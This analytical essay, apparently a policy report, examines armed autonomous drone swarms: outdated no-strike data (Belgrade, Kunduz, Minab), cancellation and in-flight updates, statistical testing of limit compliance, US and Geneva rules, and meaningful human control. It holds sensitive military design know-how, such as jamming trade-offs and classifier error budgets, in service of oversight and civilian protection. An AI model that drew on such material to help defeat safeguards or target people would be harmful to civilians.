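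The response also has to suit all 24 drones, because one jammer can affect them all at once. If each drone lands as soon as it loses its position, the jammer's operator can bring down the whole swarm and its warheads within minutes. If each keeps flying, all 24 may drift the same way in the same wind. The planner can reduce both risks by assigning the drones separate landing sites before launch and having those nearest the hospital leave first.

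## Limits that go out of date after launch

A drone with an exact position fix can still strike a clinic that opened after someone last updated the drone's map. Every mission limit reflects what people knew when they wrote it, and that information goes out of date at different rates. Records of protected sites usually become wrong over months or years, while information about where civilians are can be wrong within minutes. An attack order becomes invalid as soon as an event such as a ceasefire overrides it.

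### Old records of protected sites

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The attack killed three people and injured 20, according to news reports relayed by DVIDS, a US military news service.

In *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), the CIA's director explained the mistaken bombing to Congress. Planners wanted to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency, about 300 m from the embassy. They had its street address but no coordinates, so an intelligence officer estimated its location with a land-navigation method that gives only approximate positions, and picked the embassy by mistake. Staff then searched several databases for protected sites nearby and found none, because every database still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996, about four miles away.

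Software would have made the same mistake, because the aim point was about 6.4 km from the embassy's recorded position, almost 5.9 km more than the example mission's 550 m rule required.

US officials had visited the new embassy, and a 1997 intelligence report gave its correct location, but nobody entered it in the databases. The director said that agencies built these databases to catalogue targets and paid little attention to embassies. His account comes from the agency that made the mistake, and the Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that Beijing had rejected the claim that the bombing was an accident.

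A more recent case looks similar, though the evidence is weaker. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. According to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in the Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, the main US targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The school stood on former military land, and walls had separated it from the compound since about 2017. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the targeting database.

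These details come from officials who spoke to reporters. The Pentagon had not released its own review by mid-October 2026, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* describes plans to delay it further. Human Rights Watch's *Iran US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform Accountability* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence was a failure to take all feasible precautions. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime.

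Ending a mission sooner would not have helped in either case. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a protected site's record becomes wrong once every ten years on average. The chance that it is wrong after seven years is about 50%, while the chance that it becomes wrong during a 45-minute mission is about one in 117,000. If the search area held 50 such sites with year-old records, about five records would be wrong at launch. Planning staff can find many of these errors only by comparing the list with recent images and asking aid groups and local authorities. Sites change much faster during a battle, when an aid group may open a clinic within hours, so the list could also miss a clinic that opens during the 45-minute mission.

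### A correct list that did not reach the crew

On 3 October 2015, a US AC-130 gunship fired for 30 minutes on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The US military counted 30 dead and 37 wounded, and MSF later raised the number of dead to 42. The hospital had been on the US no-strike list for almost a year. MSF had also sent the hospital's coordinates to American commands a few days earlier, and at least 35 people received them.

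U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) describes how information about the hospital failed to reach the crew. The aircraft took off 69 minutes early, without its usual mission data. Files showing the hospital, which a headquarters had emailed at 18:47, never reached the crew's computer, and a communications system on the aircraft failed at 21:09. Nobody at the headquarters checked that the files had arrived or tried to send them another way.

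The crew watched the hospital for 68 minutes and mistook it for a Taliban-held compound that the ground commander had asked them to attack. They did not compare the hospital's coordinates with the no-strike list. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* confirms that the no-strike database had the hospital's correct location and that the crew had no ready access to the database.

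At Kunduz, unlike in Belgrade, the no-strike list was up to date, but the aircraft did not have it. For a swarm, the age of the copy on each drone is what matters. The US military responded by requiring crews to load such data before take-off, according to PBS's *Punishments but no criminal charges in U.S. attack on hospital*. That rule would have given the aircraft at Kunduz the hospital's location, but it does not protect a clinic that opens after the data are loaded.

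### How far civilians can move in 45 minutes

At 1.4 m/s, a walker covers about 3.8 km in 45 minutes, so someone that far outside the search area at launch can be inside it before the mission ends. To rule out every arrival on foot, staff would need to know who is in an area of about 145 square kilometres, six times the size of the search area. People in cars could come from much farther away.

Suppose the commander sees at launch that nobody is near a certain armoured vehicle, and that civilians come within range of a weapon's effects there once every two hours on average. If they arrive independently and at a steady rate, then:

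chance of at least one arrival in 45 minutes = 1 − e^(−45/120) ≈ 31%

This is the chance that the commander's information becomes wrong at some point, not the chance that a strike hits someone. If each person stays for ten minutes, the chance that anyone is there at a given moment is about 8%. If people arrive to take shelter and stay, that chance rises to 31% by the end of the mission. With six vehicles in similar places, the chance that civilians reach at least one of them during the mission is about 89%.

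The weakest assumption is that the rate stays steady. People flee in groups, often because of the first strike, and they tend to use the same roads. A planner who used the rate from a quiet morning would underestimate the danger just when the swarm started attacking.

### When the order itself changes

A tank looks the same a minute before and a minute after a ceasefire takes effect, so no onboard sensor can detect that the order to attack has lapsed. If the parties agree on a time before launch, the planner can set the swarm's permission to attack to end then. If they agree on a ceasefire during the mission, or if an enemy unit surrenders by radio, only a message to the swarm can stop the attacks.

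Friendly troops can move into the area as well, and a column of vehicles at 10 m/s covers 27 km in 45 minutes. Commanders can also lose track of their own side even when their radios work. When the ground commander at Kunduz ordered the strike, he believed Afghan partner forces were under threat near their objective, but their convoy was about 9 km away and not under attack.

### The duty to cancel an attack

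Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the attack may be expected to cause excessive civilian harm. A similar duty in customary law also binds states outside the Protocol.

The duty to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that it should stop binds people, so a drone cannot comply with it or violate it. Software can only carry out cancellations that someone planned in advance, such as "do not attack if a person is within 100 m of the vehicle". If headquarters learns of a ceasefire but cannot reach the swarm, nobody can cancel the attacks, even though people now know they should stop.

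A swarm leaves more time for civilians to arrive after launch than artillery does, which the law does not forbid even though nobody can recall a shell. A shell is in the air for about a minute, and in the example the chance of a civilian arriving in that time is 0.8%, compared with 31% for the swarm. A cruise missile is a better comparison because it can fly for an hour or more, but staff can study the one place it will hit, whereas the swarm may strike anywhere in 24 square kilometres. The commander also chose the 45 minutes. The Protocol sets no maximum time for which a weapon may be beyond recall, so the dispute is about whether a shorter mission or a better link was feasible at launch.

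Even when a link works, people may not use it in time. The AC-130 opened fire at 02:08, and from 02:19 MSF staff told several US commands that their hospital was under attack. One operations centre called the aircraft and asked about its target but did not order a ceasefire, and the firing went on for eight more minutes, until about 02:38. In the Belgrade case, an officer who doubted the target's location reached the command in Naples while the aircraft was on its way. Staff there thought he meant that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target.

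The nineteen-minute delay at Kunduz is long enough for the example swarm to make all six engagements. A simple remedy is to let any officer who has a serious doubt about a site put a hold on its coordinates without first having to explain the doubt to someone else. A mistaken hold would prevent some attacks, but that is less serious than the deaths that can result when someone misunderstands a doubt.

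### Four remedies compared

| Remedy | Changes it can deal with | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short expiry time | Any change, once the time has run out | A clock | Records that were already wrong at launch |
| Check before each engagement | Changes that a sensor can see | A reliable detector | Ceasefires, people indoors, unmarked sites |
| Update in flight | Anything that headquarters learns | A working link | Changes that nobody reports |
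| Self-deactivation | Weapons left over after the mission | A reliable fuze | Everything that happens during the mission |

An expiry time is the simplest remedy but also the crudest. In the example, if a commander accepts a 5% chance that civilians have arrived since the last look, the permission can last only about six minutes. A drone needs four minutes to cross the long side of the search area, so the swarm would need frequent renewals.

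With renewals, drones stop attacking if messages stop arriving. Suppose each permission lasts ten minutes and headquarters sends a new one every minute. If a ceasefire begins, headquarters stops sending, and every drone stops attacking within ten minutes, including those that have lost contact. A cancellation message has to reach all 24 drones. If each has a 95% chance of receiving it, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is only 29%. Renewals also work over a poor link. Even if 70% of the messages are lost, the chance of missing ten in a row is about 3%.

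With short permissions, a jammer can end the attacks by blocking renewals. A commander can prevent this by extending the permission to 45 minutes, but must then accept the 31%. A compromise is to give long permissions for ground that civilians cannot easily reach and short ones near roads and homes.

Checking just before each engagement helps most with civilians, because the information is then only seconds old. In the example, the chance that someone new arrives in the ten seconds before impact is about 0.14%. Most of the remaining risk comes from people the detector misses. If it finds 90% of people, and those who arrive stay, a strike at the end of the mission has about a 3% chance of going ahead with someone there.

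The same check is much less useful for protected sites. The roof of the Kunduz hospital had two MSF flags but no red cross or red crescent, so software looking only for those emblems would have found nothing. Satellite images of the Belgrade embassy showed no flags or seals. At Minab, a recent image might have been enough, since commercial images from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and children's play markings.

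Of the four remedies, only in-flight updates can tell a drone about changes its own sensors cannot detect. The Kunduz strike showed that sending updates is not enough. Each drone should acknowledge an update so that headquarters can see which drones still have the old list. Headquarters can stop renewing permission for any drone that does not acknowledge.

Self-deactivation makes the warhead harmless after a set time, as the old rules for naval mines required. At least 18 of the 24 drones will end the mission with their warheads unused. If deactivation fails 1% of the time, there is about a 17% chance that at least one of the 18 stays live, so recovery crews would have to treat all of them as dangerous.

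### Who may change a limit in flight

A swarm that accepts new limits can also accept wrong ones. An enemy's false message or a typing error could remove a hospital from the no-strike map through the same link used to add a clinic.

A planner can reduce this risk by treating the two directions differently. Let P be the set of strikes that the current limits permit. The software accepts a change automatically only if:

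P(new) ⊆ P(old)

Limits updated after launch may forbid more strikes but not allow any that were forbidden before. An update can therefore add a zone around a clinic but cannot shrink a hospital's zone. If a protected site moves, the software adds a zone at the new address and keeps the old one until the mission ends. Keeping an old zone with a radius of 550 m rules out strikes in 0.95 square kilometres, or about 4% of the search area.

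If a swarm accepts only updates that tighten its engagement limits after launch, a false message can stop it from attacking but cannot expose anyone new to attack. Stopping the swarm may still harm soldiers who depend on it, so the software should also require a digital signature on restrictions. This rule does not suit flight limits, because a new keep-out geofence can leave a drone with no permitted route.

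It also conflicts with emergency exceptions, such as letting a platoon under fire reduce the margin around the hospital. A planner who wants such an exception has to set how far it can go before launch, for example by specifying that no message, whoever signs it, can reduce the margin below 300 m.

A signature proves who sent an update, but not that the update is correct. The databases that had the wrong location for the Chinese embassy in Belgrade were official, and a signed update from the main targeting database would still have listed the Minab school as a military facility.

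Software could also infer limits from the drones' sensor data. If ambulances keep arriving at a building, it might add a no-strike zone there. It should not be able to remove a zone, for instance by inferring that a hospital has closed because no vehicles have come for half an hour. The ⊆ rule allows the first change and blocks the second.

Even inference that can only add protection may make people less careful. Officials told Bloomberg that some US Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven, Palantir's system for combining military data, and had expected it to flag old or conflicting intelligence before the Minab strike. Palantir said that finding such deficiencies was not its responsibility, and there is no evidence that the software malfunctioned. Palantir has since built tools that look for information that would disqualify a target. Commanders who expect a swarm to notice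 a clinic missing from the no-strike list may likewise spend less time checking the list before launch.

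## Testing how often a swarm stays within its limits

Any of the safeguards described so far can fail, so a commander deciding whether to launch the example swarm needs to know how often they do. Engineers can offer proofs, simulations, test flights and records of past missions. Each of these leaves out something important, and the failure rates based on them are easy to misread.

### Proofs, simulations, flights and combat

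A formal proof covers every flight its model allows, which no number of test flights can do. But it shows only that the model satisfies the formula stating the swarm's limits, and the model or the map could still be wrong.

Simulation lets engineers try thousands of missions, including ones too dangerous to fly. *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (Keno, Pioch and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator funded by DARPA in which one small unarmed drone searches for vehicles. Any flight path that crosses a keep-out zone counts as a violation, and some zones apply only at certain times. The team generated more than 9,000 variations by changing the drone's position and height, the weather and the camera noise. But all of them were set in one suburban neighbourhood, so a drone that passed every one might still fail in a city centre.

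Testing also requires scoring thousands of simulated flights, which software can do quickly. Balakrishnan and colleagues used a laptop to check simulated flocks of 3 to 15 drones, and their slowest check took about 50 seconds for an 80-second flight. They measured how fast the checks ran, not how often the swarms complied. Their method assumes that all the drones share one clock, which may not be true of a jammed swarm.

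Test flights add real wind, radios and sensors, but they are expensive, and a test range seldom has crowds or a working hospital. Combat has all of these, plus an enemy, but record-keepers see only some of the violations. One-way drones destroy their logs, and a spoofed drone's log can show no violation when there was one.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose each drone breaks a limit in 0.1% of its missions, and the drones fail independently. The chance that at least one of the 24 does so in a given mission is:

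1 − 0.999²⁴ ≈ 2.4%

Over 40 missions, the chance of at least one violation is about 62%.

Testers have to estimate from test results how often a swarm breaks its limits. If it does so in a share p of runs, the chance of n runs without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 5%. So if testers see no violations in 300 runs, they can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. With no violations, this upper bound is about 3/n. A single violation in the 300 runs would raise it to about 1.6%.

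To show that a swarm violates its limits in fewer than 0.1% of missions, testers need about 3,000 missions without a violation. At 45 minutes each, that is 94 days of continuous flying, and with six strikes per mission it would use up 18,000 one-way drones. If engineers then change the software, the earlier flights are only partial evidence of how the new version will behave.

The upper limit on the violation rate also depends on what testers count as a run. If single drones fly 300 times without a violation, the rate per drone is below about 1%, but the chance of at least one violation in a swarm of 24 independent drones could be as high as 21%. If only 30 of the 300 flights came near the hospital, the limit for flights near it is about 10%. If investigators discover only one violation in five, the true rate after 300 combat missions with no known violation is below about 5%.

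Testers can learn more from the same number of runs by concentrating on difficult conditions. Suppose strong jamming near the hospital occurs in 1% of missions, and the swarm completes 300 simulated missions under those conditions without a violation. The violation rate under strong jamming is then at most about 1%, at 95% confidence, so these conditions add at most about 1% × 1% = 0.01% to the overall rate. This estimate assumes that the simulator is realistic and that the jamming really is that rare.

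### When one mistake reaches every drone

The 2.4% figure does not hold if the drones fail for a shared reason. Suppose staff enter the wrong hospital position in one mission file in 200, and all 24 drones load the same file. A calculation that treats the drones as independent gives an 11% chance that at least one has the wrong map and practically no chance that all of them do. Both chances are actually 0.5%, because either every drone has the wrong map or none does. When the map is wrong, no drone has a correct one that could reveal the mistake.

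Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault makes several safeguards fail together. Such failures do the most damage to backup systems. Suppose the mission software and a separate monitor each fail to stop a forbidden attack once in 1,000 attempts. If they failed independently, both would fail together once in a million attempts. If a tenth of their failures have a shared cause, such as an error in a map they both use, both fail together about once in 10,000 attempts, 100 times as often.

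Repeated flights cannot measure the risk of errors in mission files if they all use the same file, since 300 such flights test only one file. Testers would need planning staff to prepare many files from real records, under realistic time pressure. They would then compare each file with what is on the ground. If one file in 200 is wrong, checking 300 files gives a 78% chance of finding at least one error.

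### An error budget for the example mission

An error budget lists the ways a mission can go wrong and estimates how much each contributes. Here a wrongful strike means one that the commander wanted to rule out, whether or not the mission file forbade it. The inputs below are assumed, not measured, and the swarm uses all six engagements:

- Specification: 2% of mission files contain an error that leads to one wrongful strike.
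- Position: in 1% of missions, an undetected position error leads to one wrongful strike.
- Identification: the classifier finds 95% of armoured vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the others, as in the earlier example with 10 armoured and 490 civilian vehicles.
- Enforcement: each drone has a 0.1% chance per mission of carrying out an attack that its software should have blocked.
- Ageing: civilians are close to a target 8% of the time, and a camera check before the strike misses them in one case out of ten.

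The table gives the expected number of wrongful strikes per mission. In the second column, the commander has left out the busy road, so only 40 civilian vehicles remain. In the third, a camera and a thermal sensor must also agree. Their errors are independent, and each sensor is as accurate as the original classifier.

| Source of error | Original plan | Road left out | Road left out, two sensors |
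|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Position | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Identification | 3.05 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Enforcement | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Ageing | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | 3.15 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

Expected numbers of wrongful strikes can be added even if the errors have related causes, although a strike that is wrong for two reasons counts twice. Identification errors make up 97% of the total in the original plan, so a better geofence would hardly change the result. With both improvements, the swarm would still make about one wrongful strike every nine missions, and ageing would be the largest source.

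The third column depends heavily on two assumptions. If the two sensors always made the same mistakes, identification would go back to 0.47. If 10% of mission files had a harmful error instead of 2%, specification would become the largest source, at 0.10. The 10% rate is hard to rule out, because participants in Siu and colleagues' experiment misjudged harmful specifications more than half the time.

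A test on an empty range with a correct mission file would measure only position and enforcement errors, which make up about 0.03 of the 0.11. A swarm could therefore score very well while most of its risk went unmeasured. The budget also gives a strike on a hospital the same weight as a strike on an empty truck, so a commander would need to assess the severity of each kind of error separately.

### What the US directive requires

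The main US policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires "rigorous" verification and realistic testing to provide enough confidence that a weapon works as expected against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. The weapon must also complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before going on, so a swarm that jamming has cut off from its operator has to stop.

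Testers also have to look for unexpected behaviour that emerges when parts of a system interact, a particular concern with swarms. Software changes made after initial operational testing need new tests to check that they have not weakened critical safety features. These duties apply regardless of how the military buys the weapon.

The example swarm would also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some weapons, such as those that defend a base under an operator's supervision, but not a swarm that searches for vehicles to attack. A substantial change in algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures requires a new review. The Deputy Secretary can waive the review in urgent cases.

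The directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend as targets, including unacceptable collateral damage. By that definition, a strike caused by a wrong map counts as unintended even if every program worked correctly. The directive gives no maximum rate for such strikes. It calls for "acceptable levels" and makes one senior official responsible for overseeing the development of minimum thresholds.

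In his 2023 annotation of the text for CNAS, a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre noted that the 2012 version required testing to "ensure" these results, while the 2023 version asks for "sufficient confidence", which he called a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, because no amount of testing can guarantee a failure rate of zero. But "sufficient confidence" is vague until someone decides what failure rate is low enough and how sure testers must be.

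The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June, so the update was due in early September. No updated text appears to have become public by early December.

### Who checks the tests

The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, evaluates whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have met the standards. A 2025 reorganisation cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) that cites the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. GAO (2026) found that the cuts limit how deeply and widely DOT&E can oversee weapons. Some DOT&E staff now handle programmes outside their expertise, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes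 risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

The office also oversees few of the weapons that the Pentagon buys through a faster procurement route. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office's list covered 15 of about 110 such programmes in February 2026. Staff told GAO that the military services could use this route to avoid some operational testing. The directive's testing requirements would still apply to an autonomous weapon bought this way, but the service might judge its own results.

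Pentagon plans for autonomous weapons put more weight on performance in the field. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes an October 2026 letter in which the two officials in charge write that competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems the military expands. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, one task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment. Exercises and combat can reveal faults that a simulator misses. But commanders notice a missed target at once and may never learn about a wrongful strike, so a system that breaks its limits could still do well on this evidence.

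### What civil aviation requires

For many small drones sold to the public, European product rules require only software that warns the pilot of a possible airspace violation. Authorities ask for more when a drone could endanger people outside its planned area. European regulators adopted SORA, a risk assessment method written by JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities. The 2019 edition, which JARUS has since revised, gives an example of a numerical requirement.

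For flights next to crowds, and in some other cases, that edition requires the chance of leaving the planned flight volume to be below one in 10,000 per flight hour. No single failure may carry the drone beyond a buffer around that volume, and developers must write the critical software to a recognised standard. The example swarm flies 18 drone-hours per mission, so at the permitted rate a drone would leave the volume in about 0.18% of missions. The assumed 0.1% chance per drone per mission is 13 times the permitted rate.

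Showing such a low rate with flight tests alone would take about 30,000 hours without a violation, so the method also accepts analysis as evidence. Under its rule on single failures, which also applies to common causes, a design would fail if one wrong map could send all 24 drones out of the area, however good its flight record. But these rules only cover where the aircraft goes, so a drone that stays inside its area and hits the wrong vehicle would satisfy all of them.

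### What is public about armed swarms

None of the public accounts described so far reports how often an armed swarm broke its boundaries or engagement rules. Keno and colleagues simulated one unarmed drone and had not yet begun live field tests. NASA's geofence tests used single unarmed aircraft. Even if all 54 flights in which NASA's later system controlled the autopilot had gone perfectly, they would show only that the failure rate was below about 5%. Fink and Westlake give a figure of more than 100,000 combat missions but don't give the number of violations.

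Armed forces may have better figures that they keep secret. The directive requires data collection after initial operational testing, but not publication of the results. When the directive appeared, Human Rights Watch (2023) called for transparent reviews and limits on waivers. Congress has since passed a section on notification of waivers, which AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* lists as enacted. A notification would show that officials had skipped a review, but not how often a weapon fails.

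### Why an adaptive enemy makes old results less useful

The statistics above assume that future missions will resemble the tests. An enemy can change the conditions without touching the drones. Suppose the enemy withdraws eight of the ten armoured vehicles from the original search area. The classifier's error rates stay the same, but the share of its detections that are correct falls from 49% to:

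1.9 / (1.9 + 9.8) ≈ 16%

About five of the swarm's six strikes would then hit civilian vehicles.

The earlier estimate for jamming is just as fragile. Jamming added at most 0.01% to the violation rate because it was rare near the hospital. If the enemy starts jamming there on every mission, the same 300 successful simulations show only that the violation rate is below about 1%. Unlike the weather, an enemy can also notice which situations the swarm handles badly, and then has a reason to create them more often.

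A commander should count mainly the missions flown since the enemy last changed its methods. If 250 of 300 clean missions took place before a new jammer appeared, the commander can conclude from the remaining 50 only that the violation rate is below about 6%. To address this, the directive requires monitoring for changes that call for more testing. It also requires testing whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly, but each quick change leaves testers less time to collect new evidence.

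Test teams can also act as the enemy and try to make the swarm break its limits. Keno and colleagues' simulator supports such attacks on the software. If a skilled team tries for a month and fails, that is better evidence than 300 routine flights that the limits will hold against an adaptive enemy, although a real enemy may have more time and better ideas.

Confidence in a limit depends least on past test rates when the limit holds by design. If six drones each carry one permission to engage, jamming cannot make the swarm exceed six engagements as long as the software that checks the permissions works. No such design exists for recognising an armoured vehicle. Recognition errors are the largest term in the original error budget, and the enemy can easily make them worse.

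## Whether setting limits in advance amounts to human control

When the example swarm takes off, its commander has already chosen the area, the type of target and the number of engagements, and will approve none of the strikes. Some people argue that the commander still controls the use of force and has simply exercised that control earlier, by setting the limits. Their argument needs four premises:

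1. A person fixes what the swarm may strike.
2. The swarm stays within what that person fixed.
3. The person can foresee the effects.
4. The person can still stop the swarm.

An officer who orders an artillery barrage does not approve each shell, yet few people would say that the officer has lost control of the guns. But the argument fails if any of its premises is false.

### Fixing a class of target

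The commander in the example specifies a class of object, armoured vehicles, and software decides which vehicles to attack. Diplomats in Geneva have argued about whether specifying a class counts as choosing a target. A group of government experts has met there since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

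On 4 September 2026 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record how the experts understood their description of a lethal autonomous weapon system. According to a United Nations transcript made by speech recognition, he distinguished between people picking out a "specific group of targets" themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified, and people setting only a category, within which the system determines which objects to engage. He said that setting a category does not exclude a weapon from the description. The example swarm is therefore autonomous, however carefully its commander drafts the limits.

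This settles only which weapons the rules cover. The experts dealt with whether a person controls them in a separate paragraph.

Another delegate wanted the description to depend on who determines the target, not on when the weapon carries out that decision. In the United Nations transcript, the delegate reasons that once people have determined specific targets, they have already made the critical judgement. This supports part of the argument, since it means control can come before the strike, but it applies only to targets that somebody has picked.

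CNAS (2021) describes an older US Army missile designed to carry six submunitions, each able to search for and attack armoured vehicles. People selected a concentrated group of targets, and the submunitions divided it among themselves. The example swarm can also make six attacks on armour, but nobody has seen the vehicles beforehand. If reconnaissance found a column first, the commander could confine attacks to a circle of 500 m radius around its position, cutting the area from 24 square kilometres to about 0.8. But a column moving at 10 m/s could leave the circle in 50 seconds, so the drones would have to be close by.

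Aurel Sari, a law scholar at the University of Exeter, argues that the legal duty to verify a target applies to the actual object the weapon will strike, so nobody can fully meet it when activating the weapon (Sari 2026). A supporter of limits could reply that verifying the area is enough if everything in it that could trigger an attack is a lawful target. This reply works for a closed military range full of enemy tanks, but not for an area with 490 civilian vehicles, some of which the classifier will flag.

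### Staying within the limits

A swarm can keep to some limits far more reliably than others. If six drones each carry permission for one strike, the cap of six strikes holds even when all contact fails. A rule to strike only armoured vehicles is weaker because it depends on the classifier. The commander therefore controls the number of strikes well and their location fairly well, but has much less control over what they hit.

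Supporters can answer that people misidentify targets too, as the crew at Kunduz did. Control has never required a perfect record, and it would be unfair to demand one only of software. But a commander who relies on limits instead of approving each strike needs to know how often those limits fail, and armed forces have not published a failure rate for swarms.

The limits must also stay as the person set them. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December that the experts discussed, would have had states ensure that a system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning in flight. The word "significantly" leaves room for dispute. If software lowered its own classifier threshold from 0.90 to 0.85, the change might count as a minor adjustment, although it could add many civilian vehicles to the target list.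 For limits set in advance to amount to human control, the software should not be able to loosen any of them.

### Foreseeing the effects

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) says that whoever activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. The campaign group Article 36 defines the problem by this lack of knowledge. Its *Targeting people* (2019) is about attacks whose planners do not set specific times and places for the use of force. In one example, a strike could happen anywhere within 24 square kilometres and at any moment in 45 minutes.

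An artillery officer does not know exactly where each shell will land, and the usual argument is that knowing the spread is enough. This works for guns because crews can measure the spread on a range, and it does not change with the number of tractors on a nearby road. A swarm's spread does change with traffic, so the commander has to know the traffic that afternoon. Even an accurate forecast can become wrong if the enemy withdraws most of the tanks.

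Foresight is also not enough. With the original numbers, the commander could predict quite accurately that three strikes would hit civilian vehicles, and the mission would still be unacceptable. One paragraph of the July 2026 draft, which the ICRC wanted to keep, would have prohibited using autonomous weapons where nobody can both anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. The premise should therefore require that the person foresee the effects, judge them acceptable and have limits that keep them within that level.

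Averages make that judgement harder. Without the busy road, the error budget gave an average of 0.57 wrongful strikes per mission. That is less than one, but if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is a little over 40%.

### Stopping the swarm

Under the December draft, states would ensure that people can deactivate an autonomous weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. This wording might allow a swarm that nobody can contact to comply by disarming its warheads at minute 45, after it has made all six strikes.

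Even with a working link, a supervisor can rarely stop an individual strike. A drone that commits to an attack from 500 m away reaches the vehicle in 20 seconds. By the braking figures used earlier, it can no longer stop in the last three seconds, so the supervisor has 17 seconds to notice the attack, study the picture and send an order. If six drones attack at once, the supervisor has under three seconds for each.

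Stopping the mission is more realistic. The ten-minute renewable permissions described earlier let a commander end the attacks even when jamming has cut the link, although the swarm could still make all six engagements in those ten minutes. The premise is therefore mostly false for an individual strike, even though it is true for the mission. The legal duty to cancel an attack can apply to either.

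### Two accounts of meaningful control

Philosophers and lawyers have tried to define the control that a person ought to have. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) rank it in five levels, which would look like this in the invented mission:

| Level | Who decides | In the invented mission |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and attacks | A pilot for each drone |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | The drones send pictures and an operator picks among them |
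| L3 | A program selects and a person must approve | The operator answers yes or no for each vehicle |
| L4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can abort | The swarm attacks while an operator watches over a working link |
| L5 | A program attacks on goals that people set beforehand | The swarm attacks with no further human involvement |

Control by limits alone ranks lowest on Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale of human control. They make L1 and L2 the default and allow exceptions only through specific rules, so a commander relying on limits alone would have to show that one of the exceptions applied. Jamming can also move a swarm from L4 to L5 without anyone deciding that it should, so a reviewer ought to judge a jammable swarm as an L5 weapon from the start.

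In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different account of human control, which better supports the argument that limits set in advance can count as control. Their first condition, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people using it and to the relevant facts around it. The second is that its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understood its capabilities and their own responsibility for it. Neither condition requires anyone to be present at the moment of the strike. Approval by an L3 operator who presses "yes" without looking might satisfy neither.

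By this measure, the example mission does only moderately well. The swarm responds to distance from the hospital and to armour, but not to surrender or to a unit's retreat, although either would give the commander a reason to hold fire. Each condition a planner adds, such as a ban on attacks with people nearby, improves the tracking, but the swarm still responds only to reasons that somebody thought of and managed to write down. The tracing condition is also harder to meet than it seems, because a commander who misreads the formula, as people often did in Siu and colleagues' experiment, does not understand what the swarm can do.

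### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

Amy McAuliffe writes in Salon that in the July 2026 strike on a gas station, which killed three civilians, operators picked the target area and software picked the final aim point. That description can fit two very different attacks.

If the operators' "area" was the gas station itself, they decided to strike it and the software chose only which part to hit, as many guided weapons do. If the area was a district, the software chose the object, and the operators may not have known that it would be a gas station. A district one kilometre square is about 127 times as large as a circle of 50 m radius, which covers 0.008 square kilometres. Anyone judging the strike would first need to know the size of the area, which McAuliffe's description does not give.

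If the operators chose a district, the software may have kept every limit they set, since the gas station was inside their area. The first premise fails if they set no limit on the type of object, because "anything in this district" does not meaningfully fix what the weapon may strike. If they did set such a limit, such as military vehicles only, the software broke it and the second premise fails. Either way, the operators could hardly blame the aim point, because people who choose part of a city can foresee that civilians will be there. It is not publicly known whether anyone could still have stopped the drone.

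This strike shows why knowing that a human chose the area is not enough to establish control. It is a single case with one public description, so it cannot show how such weapons usually behave.

### What the Geneva talks decided

The December 2025 draft came close to writing mission limits into a treaty. Its list of ways for states to ensure human judgement and control included restricting "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the experts' 2023 report had already called for limits on target types, duration and scope. The December draft would also have required a responsible chain of command, a human assessment of legal obligations and some means of deactivation, so setting good limits alone would have met only part of the requirement.

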